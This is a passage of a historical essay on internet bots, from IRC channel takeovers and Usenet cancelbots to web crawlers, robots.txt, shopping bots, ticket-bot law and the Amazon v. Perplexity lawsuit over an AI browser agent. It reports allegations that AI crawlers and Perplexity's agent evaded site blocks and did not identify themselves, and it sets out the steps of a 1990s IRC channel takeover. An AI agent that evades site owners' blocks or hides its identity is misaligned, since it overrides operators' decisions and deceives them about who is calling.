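On IRC, people caused similar chaos on purpose. Bots had become common there because channels needed guarding. A program called Eggdrop looked after a channel while its owner was away and kept a list of who was entitled to operator status. Other bots followed their owners around and removed operator status from anyone who tried to ban those owners. Gangs of mostly teenage boys wrote or downloaded bots that could defeat these guards.

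Two gang members who called themselves Flattie and Int3nSity took over #riskybus, a channel for quiz games, on 23 October, probably in 1995. They exploited a rule that no two users could have the same nickname, and a common fault, the "net split", in which the servers of an IRC network lose contact with each other. Leonard's account gives these steps:

1. Earlier that afternoon, the two placed a clonebot, a bot that makes copies of itself, on an IRC server at MIT.
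2. The server lost contact with the rest of the network. One human player from the channel was stranded on the same side as the attackers, and Flattie forced him off.
3. The clonebot produced a crowd of copies, each with the nickname of somebody in the channel. While the network was split, the real players and the copies could not clash.
4. The server reconnected. The network now had two users for every nickname and threw the real players off, though they had been using the names first.
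5. Flattie and Int3nSity were left in control of the channel.

The attack required neither a password nor a break-in. The nickname rule was meant to prevent confusion, but the clonebot created confusion faster than people could respond. Bot writers responded with a guard bot that changed its own nickname as soon as it detected someone else being disconnected this way. This protected the guard bot but not people who were slower to react.

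### ARMM answers itself

A Usenet user could delete a post by sending a cancel message, which asked servers to remove their copies. Servers were supposed to ignore cancels from anyone except the original author, but forging the author's name was easy. Skirvin's guide *Cancel Messages* (1999) defines a cancelbot as a program that looks for posts matching a pattern and sends cancels for them.

Richard Depew, an Ohio Usenet user who thought anonymity made people irresponsible, wrote one of the first bots to moderate newsgroup posts after they appeared. He called it ARMM, for Automated Retroactive Minimal Moderation. In an ordinary moderated newsgroup, someone approves each post before it appears.

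On 31 March 1993 he started running ARMM in news.admin.policy, a group where people discussed how to run Usenet. The program searched for posts that appeared to be anonymous from their headers, the lines giving details such as sender and subject, and posted a message in response to each one. It also classified its own messages as anonymous, so it kept responding to them until someone turned it off several hours later. Skirvin attributed the failure to a spelling error.

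Accounts differ on what ARMM was meant to do. Leonard wrote that it would repost anonymous messages with a warning attached, while the Jargon File's entry *ARMM* describes it as cancelling them and dates the accident a day earlier. The loop would have worked the same way in either case, because the program's own output met its test for which messages to act on.

ARMM produced only about 200 messages, but each one added text to the headers of the one before, until a single header filled several screens. If every message added the same amount, *k*, then the *n*th carried *nk*, and 200 messages carried

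*k*(1 + 2 + … + 200) = 20,100*k*

Without the growth, the total would have been 200*k*, about a hundredth as much. The messages crashed at least one mail system, and people who paid by the amount they received were charged for all of them. A check to skip ARMM's own posts would have prevented the cascade.

The same day, a user named Joel Furr called the flood "spam". In *Origin of the term "spam" to mean net abuse*, Templeton believes this was the first use of the word for a Usenet posting. MUD players already used it for flooding a conversation or a database, and they had probably taken it from a Monty Python sketch in which the word drowns out everything else. Depew apologised and used the word himself.

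People kept using cancelbots after the accident. Skirvin thought a later, misconfigured cancelbot was worse, because it cancelled everything from netcom.com, an internet provider. He advised anyone writing a cancelbot to test it first in a newsgroup that existed only on their own server. Loops also remained common. In December 1995, a subscriber to a mailing list about web robots turned on an automatic holiday reply, which began replying to its own replies.

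### Serdar Argic

In 1993 and early 1994, someone using the name Serdar Argic posted megabytes of text to newsgroups, claiming that Armenians had massacred millions of Turks. The claim reversed the history of the Armenian genocide in the Ottoman Empire during the First World War. In the groups Argic visited, about every other post seemed to be Argic's, and people who wanted to discuss anything else gave up.

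Many users believed that Argic was a bot that searched Usenet for words such as "Turkey" and "Armenia" and replied to whatever it found. The best evidence was a reply to a post whose only connection with Turkey was the phrase "turkey casserole" in the signature that its author added to every message.

Leonard treated this as a theory, but Internet Underground stated it as fact. The magazine added that Argic's attacks increased every year around Thanksgiving, though it dated them to around 1988, several years earlier than Leonard did. An unnamed source told the magazine that the Turkish secret service was paying the operator, but nothing else in either account supports that.

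The casserole reply makes it likely that software chose the targets, but a person could still have sent the posts by running a search and pasting a prepared text under each result without reading it. Leonard also noted that people suspected of running such bots mixed automatic posts with their own to confuse anyone investigating. Argic may well have been a cyborg in Gorwa and Guilbeault's sense, an early case of a problem that returned with political accounts on social media.

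In 1994 users petitioned UUNet, a large internet provider, to cut off Argic's site, but the posts stopped before UUNet acted. The newsgroups' readers cared less about who or what was writing the posts than about their volume, which would have been just as bad if a person had typed them all by hand.

### Bans, a central bot and signed warnings

Most operators on EFNet, the main IRC network, disliked bots. Many banned bots and cut off users they caught running one. But a bot connected to any server could reach channels across the whole network, so the bans failed if even one server allowed bots. The operators also quarrelled constantly and could not agree on changes to the system.

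Some users left and set up networks with different rules. The best known was Undernet, which banned private guard bots. Anyone who created a channel there registered it with a committee, and a central program called Xbot then protected it. Gangs usually began a takeover by disabling the guard bot, and in early 1996 no one had yet managed to remove Xbot's ops. Undernet's users told Leonard that the system had made the network much more peaceful. He expected someone to get around it eventually, and Int3nSity boasted to him about what the gangs would be able to do in a few months.

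Undernet's solution worked because the committee controlled both the rules and the bot, which no group did on EFNet. But users had to trust the committee with powers that a channel's creator previously held alone.

Usenet had no central authority that could do the same. Volunteers used cancelbots against spam, and most users accepted this as long as the volunteers judged posts by the number of copies and not by their content. Other people used the same method to censor posts. Someone cancelled posts that quoted secret Church of Scientology texts, and in September 1996 several unknown attackers cancelled tens of thousands of messages, some of them in a group about Israeli culture. A volunteer, Chris Lewis, reposted nearly all of them.

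Even when a cancelbot was well meant, its operator could be hard to hold to account. By the late 1990s, a bot called Cosmo Roadkill was cancelling most of Usenet's spam. It made mistakes, and according to Skirvin, its operator never answered complaints.

NoCeM, pronounced "no see 'em", instead let readers choose whose spam notices to trust. Someone who spotted spam sent out a notice listing the offending posts, with a cryptographic signature that was very hard to forge. A reader's software checked the signature and hid the posts only if the reader trusted the sender. The posts stayed on the servers unless an administrator acted on the notice, so a mistaken or malicious notice could do far less harm than a bad cancel message.

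NoCeM's weakness was that people had to install it and decide whom to trust. The first version ran mostly on Unix computers, and in 1999 Skirvin wrote that it was only slowly gaining support. Attackers also flooded the newsgroup that carried the warnings with forgeries and cancels. NoCeM never replaced cancelbots. Some years later, Templeton credited both, along with server filters, with keeping Usenet working at all. He added that the people who brought its spam under control were applying Depew's principles "with better software engineering skills".

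### From channel bots to botnets

Eggdrop owners could link their bots into what they called a botnet, so that the bots shared information and guarded channels together. There was nothing sinister about these botnets, since each bot ran on a computer whose owner had put it there. But people also swapped scripts that they did not understand. Living Internet's *IRC Scripts & Robots* warns readers never to run a script unless they wrote it or completely trust its source, because they could lose control of their machine.

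Attackers found they could install such a program on a stranger's computer without the owner knowing. The program then connected to an IRC channel, much as Julia connected to a MUD, and waited for commands. PrettyPark, a worm that spread by email in 1999, worked this way and could send its author the passwords it found. IRC suited the purpose because everyone in a channel receives each line at once, so a single command could reach every infected computer. The hidden program was a bot in the ordinary IRC sense, and people came to call the computer it controlled a bot as well.

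In 1996, website operators told Leonard that they did not expect bots to overwhelm them. A home modem was too slow to bring down a server, and a company with a fast enough connection would not dare, because the server's logs would show where the requests came from. Botnets removed both protections. Roughly 1,600 home modems of the time could together match a T3 line, a connection of about 45 million bits a second that an internet company might have had. The logs would lead only to the owners of the hijacked computers, most of whom did not know they were taking part.

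## Web crawlers and shopping bots

The server logs that website operators relied on in 1996 recorded very little about visitors. To get a page, a browser sends the server a short request. The server receives the network address the request came from and a line of text, called the user-agent, giving the software's name. Any program can send the same request and put any name in that line. Route Fifty's *Let Web bots do the grunt work*, a guide from December 1995, told government offices that a server did not need to distinguish bots from people, since it responded to both the same way.

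Most website owners built their sites for people. Those who wanted to keep bots out had to rely on the bots' programmers to cooperate or find a way to detect the bots, and some owners later went to court.

### How a crawler works

A crawler starts with a list of addresses. It fetches the first page, saves or indexes the text, and searches the page's code for links. It adds any new ones to the end of the list and moves on to the next address. If every page has ten links to pages the crawler has not seen, one starting page leads to 1,000 pages after three steps and a million after six. The crawler must also keep a record of the pages it has visited, or it will endlessly refetch two pages that link to each other.

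A web crawler stays on its own computer and sends requests to other servers, although names like "crawler" and "wanderer" suggest that it travels. A person reading a site might request one page a minute, while a crawler making ten requests a second would request 600. Considerate programmers make their crawlers pause between requests to the same server.

Matthew Gray, a student at MIT, wrote one of the first crawlers, the World Wide Web Wanderer, in 1993 to measure how fast the web was growing. It found 130 sites that June and more than 600 by the end of the year. Early versions fetched some pages hundreds of times a day, which slowed the servers. Other crawlers caused similar problems, and a few triggered actions, such as casting a vote, by following links.

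Web robots could still overload networks even after equipment improved. In November 1995, according to Leonard, a search robot running on several Norwegian servers reached the World Birthday Web, a site run by Thomas Boutell, and began requesting hundreds of pages, which linked to thousands more elsewhere. The traffic brought Boutell's internet provider to a halt. The provider recovered only by blocking an entire network of Norwegian addresses, which also cut off everyone else on that network.

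### A file that asks crawlers to stay out

Martijn Koster, a programmer in England whose server had suffered from a crawler, proposed a simpler solution in February 1994. A site's owner would put a text file called robots.txt at a fixed address on the site, and crawlers would read it before anything else. By the end of June, members of a mailing list for robot authors had agreed on a format. Gorwa and Guilbeault credit the file to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, but the IETF did not adopt it until much later.

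A short file might contain these lines:

```
User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

The site's owner uses the first two lines to ask ExampleBot to stay off the whole site, and the others to ask every other crawler to avoid the drafts folder. A crawler that finds no file treats the whole site as open, so the spelling of the file's name matters. Route Fifty told its readers to call it ROBOT.TXT, and anyone who did so would have set no limits.

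In his 1994 document, Koster acknowledged that nobody enforced the rules and that future robots might ignore them. The robots.txt file cannot block requests or identify a crawler that gives a false name. It is also public, so a malicious visitor can use it to find folders the owner would rather hide.

Asking crawlers to stay away worked well for years. At first, few people wrote crawlers, and many of them knew each other from a mailing list. Search companies also depended on the goodwill of site owners, who wanted searchers to find their pages. An owner who asked a search company not to crawl a site usually had a good reason, and the company lost little by complying.

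In September 2022 the IETF published the rules as a formal standard, RFC 9309, written by Koster and three Google engineers. It settled some cases the 1994 version had left open. If two rules conflict, for example, a crawler should follow the one that matches more of the page's address. If the server reports that there is no robots.txt, the crawler may fetch anything, but if the server returns an error because it has failed, the crawler must treat the whole site as closed. Compliance remained voluntary, and the standard states that the rules are not a form of access authorisation.

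### Why the bargain weakened

A search engine copies a page and may send its owner visitors in return, but a company that copies the page to train a language model may send none. An assistant that summarises the page also gives readers less reason to visit. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, estimated that in June 2025 Google fetched 14 pages for every visitor it sent to a site, compared with 1,700 for OpenAI and 73,000 for Anthropic. These ratios somewhat overstate the imbalance, because visits from a phone app often carry no record of where they came from, but this can't account for such large differences.

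The AI companies divided their crawlers by purpose. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training material and OAI-SearchBot to build a search index, so a site owner can block one and allow the other. A third program, ChatGPT-User, fetches a page when a user's question requires it. Perplexity, an AI search company, has a similar program, which according to its documentation generally ignores robots.txt because a user requested the page.

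This distinction is reasonable, since nobody expects a browser to check robots.txt before opening a page. But a site owner who objects to AI summaries will object just as much whether the company copied the page last month or a second ago.

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of evading websites' blocks on its crawlers. Cloudflare had set up new websites that no search engine listed, with a robots.txt file that excluded all bots, and then asked Perplexity about them. Perplexity's answers included details from the sites. Cloudflare reported that when it blocked Perplexity's named crawlers, requests continued from a program that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had confused crawling with fetching pages for users, and had attributed another company's traffic to it.

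TollBit, which helps publishers charge bots for access, found that the share of AI bot requests that ignored robots.txt on its customers' sites rose from about 3 per cent at the end of 2024 to 13 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. Cloudflare and TollBit both sell remedies for the problem they measured. Most requests in their figures still complied, but a site owner can't count on every crawler to do so.

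American law has done little to make robots.txt enforceable. The publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI, by ignoring the file, had broken a law against bypassing technical locks on copyrighted work. A federal judge in New York rejected that claim in December 2025 and compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. Website owners have increasingly turned to blocking crawlers instead. Since July 2025 Cloudflare has blocked AI crawlers by default for new customers, and it has also tested a system that charges crawlers for each page.

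### What "half of web traffic" counts

Imperva, another security company, reported in 2025 that bots had produced 51 per cent of web traffic in 2024. It classed 37 per cent of all traffic as coming from bad bots, such as programs that try stolen passwords, and 14 per cent as coming from good bots, such as search crawlers. Gorwa and Guilbeault had already warned against using such figures to measure how many fake people are on social media.

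Bot traffic is usually measured in requests, and a browser tends to make far more of them per page than a bot does. A browser fetches the text and then, say, 49 images, scripts and other files. Most crawlers skip the images, as Route Fifty noted in 1995, and may fetch only the text. If 100 people and 100 text-only crawlers each visit one page, bots account for half of the page views but only 100 of 5,100 requests, or about 2 per cent. A company that counts only page requests will therefore find a much larger share of bots than one that counts every file. Cloudflare has usually put bots at around 30 per cent of all requests.

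A single crawler can make millions of requests, so these figures don't show that half of the web's visitors are programs. Each company also measures only its own customers' sites, and sites that pay for protection against bots may attract more of them. The figures may also be too low, because a bot that imitates a browser well enough is counted as a person. An agent that shops inside a person's own browser is hard to classify as either a bot or a person.

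### BargainFinder and Kasbah

Shopping bots raised the question of permission in a new form, because they could harm a shop without slowing its server. In 1995 Andersen Consulting released BargainFinder, which compared the prices of music CDs. When a user typed the name of an album, the program submitted it to the search forms of about nine online shops, picked the price out of each page that came back, and listed the results.

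About a third of the shops blocked BargainFinder. In *Agent-mediated Electronic Commerce*, a 1998 survey, the MIT researchers Robert Guttman, Alexandros Moukas and Pattie Maes explained that these shops didn't want to compete on price alone. They had paid for reviews and recommendations that BargainFinder's users never saw. But about as many little-known shops asked Andersen Consulting to include them, since a low price was their best chance of attracting customers.

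BargainFinder was easy to block because all its requests came from Andersen's computers. Jango, a later shopping program, sent its requests from each customer's own browser, so they looked to shops like visits from ordinary customers. Guttman and colleagues presented this as a solution to the blocking problem, though it worked against shops that had chosen to refuse such programs.

Maes and her student Anthony Chavez avoided the dispute with Kasbah, a marketplace for agents that they built at MIT in 1996. A buyer told an agent what to look for, what price to offer first, the highest price to accept, and the deadline for the deal. Sellers gave their agents similar instructions. Buying agents made bids, and selling agents could answer only yes or no.

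The buyer also chose how quickly the agent would raise its bid. If the first offer is *b*₀, the limit is *b*₁ and the deadline is *T* days away, the bid on day *t* is

*b*(*t*) = *b*₀ + (*b*₁ − *b*₀)(*t*/*T*)*ᵏ*

An "anxious" agent used *k* = 1 and a "cool-headed" one *k* = 2. With a first offer of $10, a limit of $20 and ten days to buy, the anxious agent would bid $15 on day five and the cool-headed agent $12.50. A "frugal" agent waited even longer before raising its bid. The cool-headed agent might pay less than the anxious one, but it ran a greater risk that somebody else would buy the item first.

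These strategies were very simple, and Chavez and Maes found that people were disappointed when an agent did something a person never would, such as accepting an offer when a better one was available. Unlike Kasbah's participants, most online shops had not agreed to deal with agents.

### eBay v. Bidder's Edge

In May 2000, a federal court in California decided a case that tested a website's right to refuse bots. The auction site eBay had sued Bidder's Edge, whose website let people search more than a hundred auction sites at once. About 69 per cent of the items in the Bidder's Edge database came from eBay.

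eBay had allowed the crawling for a time in 1999 while the two companies negotiated a licence. It wanted Bidder's Edge to search eBay only when a user asked for something. Bidder's Edge wanted to copy the listings regularly into its own database, which would give its users faster results. The talks failed, eBay asked it to stop, and by November eBay had blocked 169 network addresses. Bidder's Edge kept crawling through proxy servers, computers that pass on requests so that they seem to come from somewhere else.

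The Bidder's Edge crawler made about 100,000 requests a day to eBay's site. By eBay's figures, it accounted for up to 1.53 per cent of the site's requests and 1.10 per cent of the data the site sent out. Bidder's Edge put the maximums at 1.11 and 0.70 per cent. eBay did not show that the crawler had crashed its site or noticeably slowed it.

eBay relied on an old legal claim called trespass to chattels, which covers interference with someone's movable property. Judge Ronald Whyte accepted that this could include sending unwanted requests to a computer. Bidder's Edge argued that it had used only a small part of eBay's capacity. Whyte answered that it had still deprived eBay of that part, and that others would probably follow if he allowed it. On eBay's figures, it would take about 65 crawlers of the same size to match all the traffic that eBay was then receiving.

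Whyte ordered Bidder's Edge to stop using automated programs to copy eBay's listings without permission. The order did not stop the company from using information collected by hand. Bidder's Edge appealed, but it closed its site and settled in early 2001, before a higher court reviewed the decision.

Law professors who supported the appeal warned that the reasoning would also threaten search engines. They argued that nobody can own the fact that a camera is on sale for $80, but a site could control such facts by controlling the only practical way of collecting them. In *The Trouble with Trespass* (2000), Dan Burk objected that Whyte had nearly removed the need to prove harm. A landowner can sue someone for walking across a field, but trespass to chattels had traditionally required some damage to the property or loss of its use.

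California's supreme court largely adopted the critics' view in 2003. Ken Hamidi, a former employee of the chipmaker Intel, had sent emails criticizing the company to thousands of its staff. The court ruled by four votes to three that this was not trespass, because the emails had not damaged Intel's computers or impaired how they worked. The majority said the eBay case was different because it involved the threat of many more crawlers. That leaves Whyte's decision resting on its most speculative part, the threat of 64 other crawlers that never appeared.

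### Ticket bots

A ban is easier to justify for ticket bots, because seats are limited and the bots take them from people who want to go. In 2016 New York's attorney general reported that one broker's bot had bought 1,012 tickets to a U2 concert in a minute, although the seller had announced a limit of four per customer. Ticket bots fill in purchase forms faster than a person can. Brokers use them with many accounts, payment cards and network addresses, so that a bulk purchase looks like purchases by many different fans. They also use software or paid workers to solve CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to distinguish people from programs.

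Congress passed the Better Online Ticket Sales Act, or BOTS Act, in December 2016. For events at venues holding more than 200 people, it forbids getting around a ticket seller's security measures or purchase limits, and knowingly selling tickets obtained that way. The act allows bots that buy tickets within the seller's rules, and it may also apply to people who evade the limits by hand.

The Federal Trade Commission did not bring its first cases under the Act until January 2021, when it acted against three ticket brokers in New York. They agreed to more than $31 million in penalties but had to pay only $3.7 million because they could not afford the rest. In August 2025 the commission sued Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker that denied using bots, alleging that it had used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert. This was an average of fewer than six tickets per account,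 and the limit was six, so each account might have appeared to follow the rules.

A month later the commission and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its owner, Live Nation. They alleged that Ticketmaster had knowingly let brokers exceed its ticket limits, then profited again by reselling the brokers' tickets. If so, Ticketmaster had a financial reason not to stop the brokers, and a better CAPTCHA would not have helped much.

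### Amazon v. Perplexity

By 2025 a shopping agent could use almost any online shop without special support from the shop. The blog Educated Guesswork explains that an agent in an AI browser acts as the user, with the same links, buttons and forms. The shop also doesn't get to decide whether its customers use such an agent.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser with an optional agent called the Assistant. According to the appeals court's opinion, *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026), when a user asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site. The browser carries them out on the user's own computer, so the shop's server receives requests only from that computer, as it did with Jango.

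The Assistant did not identify itself in the user-agent line; if it had, Amazon could have blocked it. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that, according to the complaint, Amazon used another method to block Comet from customers' accounts on 19 August 2025, and Perplexity released a version that got around the block within 24 hours. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed how the Assistant identified itself after a block. Amazon argued that a trespass was no less unlawful because it involved "code rather than a lockpick", Insurance Journal (2025) reported. Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying.

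Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law dating from 1984. It had to show, among other things, that Perplexity had intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation. In March 2026 the district court found this likely and ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of customers' accounts. The judge accepted that the customers had given permission but held that Amazon had not. The lawyer Kieran McCarthy recalled in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) that he had called this ruling "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the law to AI agents.

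The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, put the order on hold and heard the appeal in June. At the hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be handing Perplexity a key, which it then used to enter Amazon's computers. Stockopedia reported that another judge, John Hinderaker, asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?"

On 4 August the court cancelled the order. Judge Milan Smith wrote that the law applies to a person who accesses a computer, and that the Assistant is a tool. On the evidence so far, the customer was the person using it to enter Amazon's site. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but its servers never communicated with Amazon's. Smith added that if Perplexity were guilty of unauthorised access, customers who used the Assistant might be guilty of helping it, and he doubted that Congress had meant to make them criminals.

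Amazon had reasonable support from a 2016 case in which the same court held Power Ventures liable for continuing to send messages through Facebook, with its users' permission, after Facebook told it to stop. Smith distinguished that case partly because the earlier judges had assumed that Power accessed Facebook's computers and had discussed only whether that access was authorised. Under Smith's reasoning, a company that sends requests from its own servers would have a weaker defence than one whose agent runs on the customer's computer, even though the customer has delegated the same task in both cases.

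### Delegating, refusing and knowing who is calling

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity in court, argues that users, not Perplexity, operate the Assistant. A customer may ask a friend to find the cheapest kettle, and a browser already fills in addresses and card numbers on request. An agent shopping for one person doesn't overload a server as the early crawlers did, or take hundreds of concert seats. A shop that can exclude any software it dislikes can also exclude software that helps customers spend less.

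Amazon has a financial reason to want people to do their own browsing. PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit* points out that Amazon's $68.6 billion advertising business depends on shoppers seeing ads. Amazon also launched its own AI agents in 2025.

Amazon's stated concerns are still worth taking seriously. An agent signed in to someone's account can see private information and may buy the wrong thing, and the shop may have to deal with the complaint. When it asked the court to reconsider, Amazon argued that website owners were best placed to guard against "rogue actions and unintended consequences", according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). But its evidence of actual danger was thin. Smith noted that only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website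 was not Amazon's.

Amazon's request that agents identify themselves seems more modest than a demand to keep them out, but Amazon had already told Perplexity that its agents were not welcome. If the Assistant had identified itself honestly in its user-agent line, Amazon would have blocked it. A shop could use the information to investigate a faulty order or ask the customer to confirm a large one. But a duty to identify agents would be easier to defend if it limited the reasons for which a shop could refuse them. Without a limit, the shop can veto its customers' choice of software, which is more than it needs to protect their accounts.

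The Ninth Circuit did not decide how far either right extends. Smith limited the ruling to the meaning of "access" in the hacking laws and left open whether Perplexity might be liable on other grounds, including torts. One such tort is trespass to chattels, though since the Intel decision Amazon would need to show harm to its computers. Smith also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that on 10 September the court rejected Amazon's latest attempt to restore the ban.

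Amazon then turned to contract law. On 21 September it filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). The evening before, Amazon had begun blocking Meta's new assistant, Muse, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon complained that Muse didn't identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent could use passwords without seeing them.

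Amazon could not use Koster's robots.txt file to exclude Muse because, as Manic (2026) pointed out in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, there was no user-agent for the file to name. Muse's users instead saw a popup saying that an unauthorised AI agent violated the Conditions of Use. Those conditions most clearly bind Amazon's customers, who had agreed to them. To enforce them against the company behind an agent, Amazon would probably have to show that the company had also accepted them or had led customers to break them.

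## Personal assistants from the Knowledge Navigator to Siri and Alexa

In October 1987 Apple's chief executive, John Sculley, ended a speech to university computing staff with *Knowledge Navigator*, a five-minute film about a computerized personal assistant. In the film, a professor turns on a tablet and a software agent appears on the screen as a butler in a bow tie. The agent tells him who has called and helps him gather material for a talk on deforestation in the Amazon. According to Center Centre's *Knowledge Navigator Deconstructed*, it also sends data to a colleague when he asks and reminds him that his mother wants him to pick up a cake.

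Apple did not have the tablet computer shown in its Knowledge Navigator film. The tablet was a wooden model, and the film took about six weeks and $60,000 to make, according to Hugh Dubberly, one of its makers (Dubberly Design Office, 2007). He and his colleagues included a talking agent partly because the professor in the film would otherwise have sat in silence, "pointing mysteriously at a screen". They expected viewers to recognise the film as science fiction. Bud Colligan, who paid for it out of his marketing budget, recalled that it had nothing to do with Apple's product strategy (Dubberly Design Office, *How the Knowledge Navigator video came about*). But Apple showed it again at a trade show in January 1988, because the planned talk on product strategy was not ready, and the press hailed it as the company's new vision.

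Other computer makers soon made similar films. At the MIT Media Laboratory, Pattie Maes and Robyn Kozierok, Foner's colleague who had tried out Julia, thought nobody yet knew how to build what the films showed. They began with a program that sorted email.

### How Maes's mail agent decided

Maes and Kozierok (1993), in *Learning Interface Agents*, saw problems with the two usual ways of building a helper. Users could write rules for it, but they had to notice when a rule would help, express it in an abstract language and keep it up to date. Engineers could instead supply the knowledge in advance, but this took a lot of work and could not allow for one person's changing habits. Their agent at MIT started with very little knowledge and learned by watching its user. This could work only if the user repeated many of the same actions.

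Each time the user dealt with a message, the agent stored the action along with details such as the sender, the recipients and the keywords in the subject line. When a new message arrived, the agent looked for the most similar stored messages, usually about five. It gave more weight to details that had predicted the user's actions well. For example, if the user filed nearly everything from one mailing list in the same folder, the list's name counted heavily.

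Every stored message had a distance *d* from the new one, and added 1/*d* to the score of the action the user had taken. Suppose the user had filed four of the five closest messages, at distances of 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, and deleted the other, at 0.8. Filing scores 5 + 2.5 + 2 + 2 = 11.5 and deleting scores 1.25, so the agent predicts filing. It then works out how confident to be:

confidence = (1 − (*d*ₚ/*n*ₚ) / (*d*ₒ/*n*ₒ)) × (*n*ₚ + *n*ₒ)/*N*

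Here *d*ₚ is the distance to the closest message with the predicted action, and *n*ₚ is the number of such messages close enough to count. *d*ₒ and *n*ₒ are the corresponding distance and number for messages with other actions, and *N* is the number of messages the agent looked up. In this case the confidence is (1 − 0.05/0.8) × 5/5, or about 0.94.

The user set two thresholds for each kind of action. The agent made a suggestion when its confidence passed the "tell-me" threshold, and acted without asking when it passed the higher "do-it" threshold. With thresholds of 0.3 and 0.8, it would file this message by itself. In another case, only three stored messages are close enough to count. Two were filed, the nearer at a distance of 0.4, and one was deleted, at a distance of 0.5. The confidence falls to (1 − 0.2/0.5) × 3/5 = 0.36, so the agent only suggests filing. A cautious user could set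 a higher do-it threshold for deleting, which is harder to undo.

The agent could list everything it had done and explain a prediction by pointing to similar past messages. Users could also teach it directly by making up a message from a particular sender and dragging it into a folder. Maes and Kozierok expected people to trust the agent more readily if its abilities grew gradually, because users would have time to learn how it made decisions.

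Their evidence came from simulated users. Seven versions of a similar agent for arranging meetings learned to make mostly correct predictions and gave low confidence to nearly all the wrong ones. Real users are less consistent, and the tests could not show whether those users would choose sensible thresholds or read the agent's reports.

Maes brought the idea to a wider audience in a 1994 article, "Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload". In a passage reproduced by Elon University, she called the agent a "personal assistant" and proposed that it also learn from other people's agents. A new agent would then not have to work out for itself that personal letters usually matter more than mailing lists.

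### Direct control or delegation

By this time companies were selling much simpler programs as assistants. Foner's chapter *Agents and appropriation* describes At Your Service, whose animated character Phil greeted Macintosh owners and told them when to rest their hands. Critics worried more about what would happen if agents became capable.

The best-known critic was Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland, who had coined the term "direct manipulation" in 1982 for interfaces in which people point at things on the screen, see the result immediately and can easily undo it. He and Maes debated in public twice in early 1997, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from the debates.

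Maes argued that people would have to delegate tasks to software, just as people with too much to do delegate to others. Twenty years earlier, a computer contained only what its user had put there. Now it also gave access to the web, which changed constantly and had no overall order. Most new users had no training, and they were using computers for more and more tasks. She thought people would need to delegate even if interfaces improved, because they don't want to do some jobs at all. She said she would still take her car to a mechanic even if it had a perfect interface for repairing the engine.

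Shneiderman replied that designers had barely begun to use human eyesight. He wanted to put thousands of items on the screen at once, and showed a chart of 4,700 young offenders' cases with some strange lines in it. The lines were drug arrests from a single county, all brought in on the same day, though his group had first suspected a fault in the program. He doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything an eye might notice in a tenth of a second.

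His main concern was responsibility. People can take responsibility for what they do with a program if they can predict its effects, and he thought talk of intelligent agents made the computer seem responsible instead. Unpredictable automation could also be useless when it was most needed, because operators in cockpits and nuclear control rooms switch off systems they are unsure about. Maes agreed that people should take responsibility for their agents. She had deliberately chosen tasks where mistakes would do little harm, such as recommending a web page.

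By the end, Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than the title suggests. Maes said that agents needed a good ordinary interface alongside them and that the most successful agents were nearly invisible. Shneiderman conceded "half a point" on software that adapts out of sight, as a car engine does, as long as users can still predict how it will respond to them.

Maes was right that nobody could chart the whole web as Shneiderman had charted court cases, which came sorted by date and offence. But her argument shows only that people need help with the web, and a search engine can help while leaving the user to decide what to look for. Shneiderman's point about responsibility is stronger, though his example shows how hard it is to apply. Someone who borrowed his autofocus camera to photograph one of the debates did not know that it focused on the centre of the picture, and almost all the photos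 were blurred. Shneiderman divided the blame among himself, the borrower and perhaps the manufacturer.

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, would have rejected even an invisible agent. In *Agents of Alienation*, he argued that a program becomes an agent only in its user's mind, and that the same program could be an ordinary filter if people understood and edited what it did. In his view, people who believe a program is smart defer to it and start to think of it as a person. They then begin to see themselves as like the computer, and limit themselves to what its categories can express. If the program also keeps a model of them, they come to behave in ways that fit it. As an example, he said that owners of the Newton, Apple's handheld computer, contorted themselves to make it look clever.

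People make allowances for programs, as ELIZA's users did, but Lanier gave no evidence for his larger claim that this changes what they think a person is. He accepted that letting users edit their profile would answer his objection, but said the result would no longer be an agent. By that standard, Maes's mail agent was already partly a filter, since its users could correct it and decide when it might act. Lanier praised the mail program Eudora as one of the few programs that left people in charge. MIT News reported in 1995 that Maes's group had built a version of the agent to work with Eudora.

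### Bob and the paperclip

The Stanford researchers Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves had found that people treat computers as social beings. Designers at Microsoft saw this as an opportunity, since a friendlier character might help people who found computers as intimidating as an impatient expert. Nass and Reeves wrote a paper on "seductive interfaces" with Karen Fries, one of the leaders of the product Microsoft Bob.

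Microsoft showed Bob in January 1995. It replaced the usual screen with a cartoon house, where the user clicked on a pad of paper to write a letter or a chequebook to manage money. A cartoon dog gave advice, and the program stored airlines' addresses for complaints about lost luggage. Bob failed, and the former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky recalls in Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown* that technologists did not accept the decorative layer it put over Windows.

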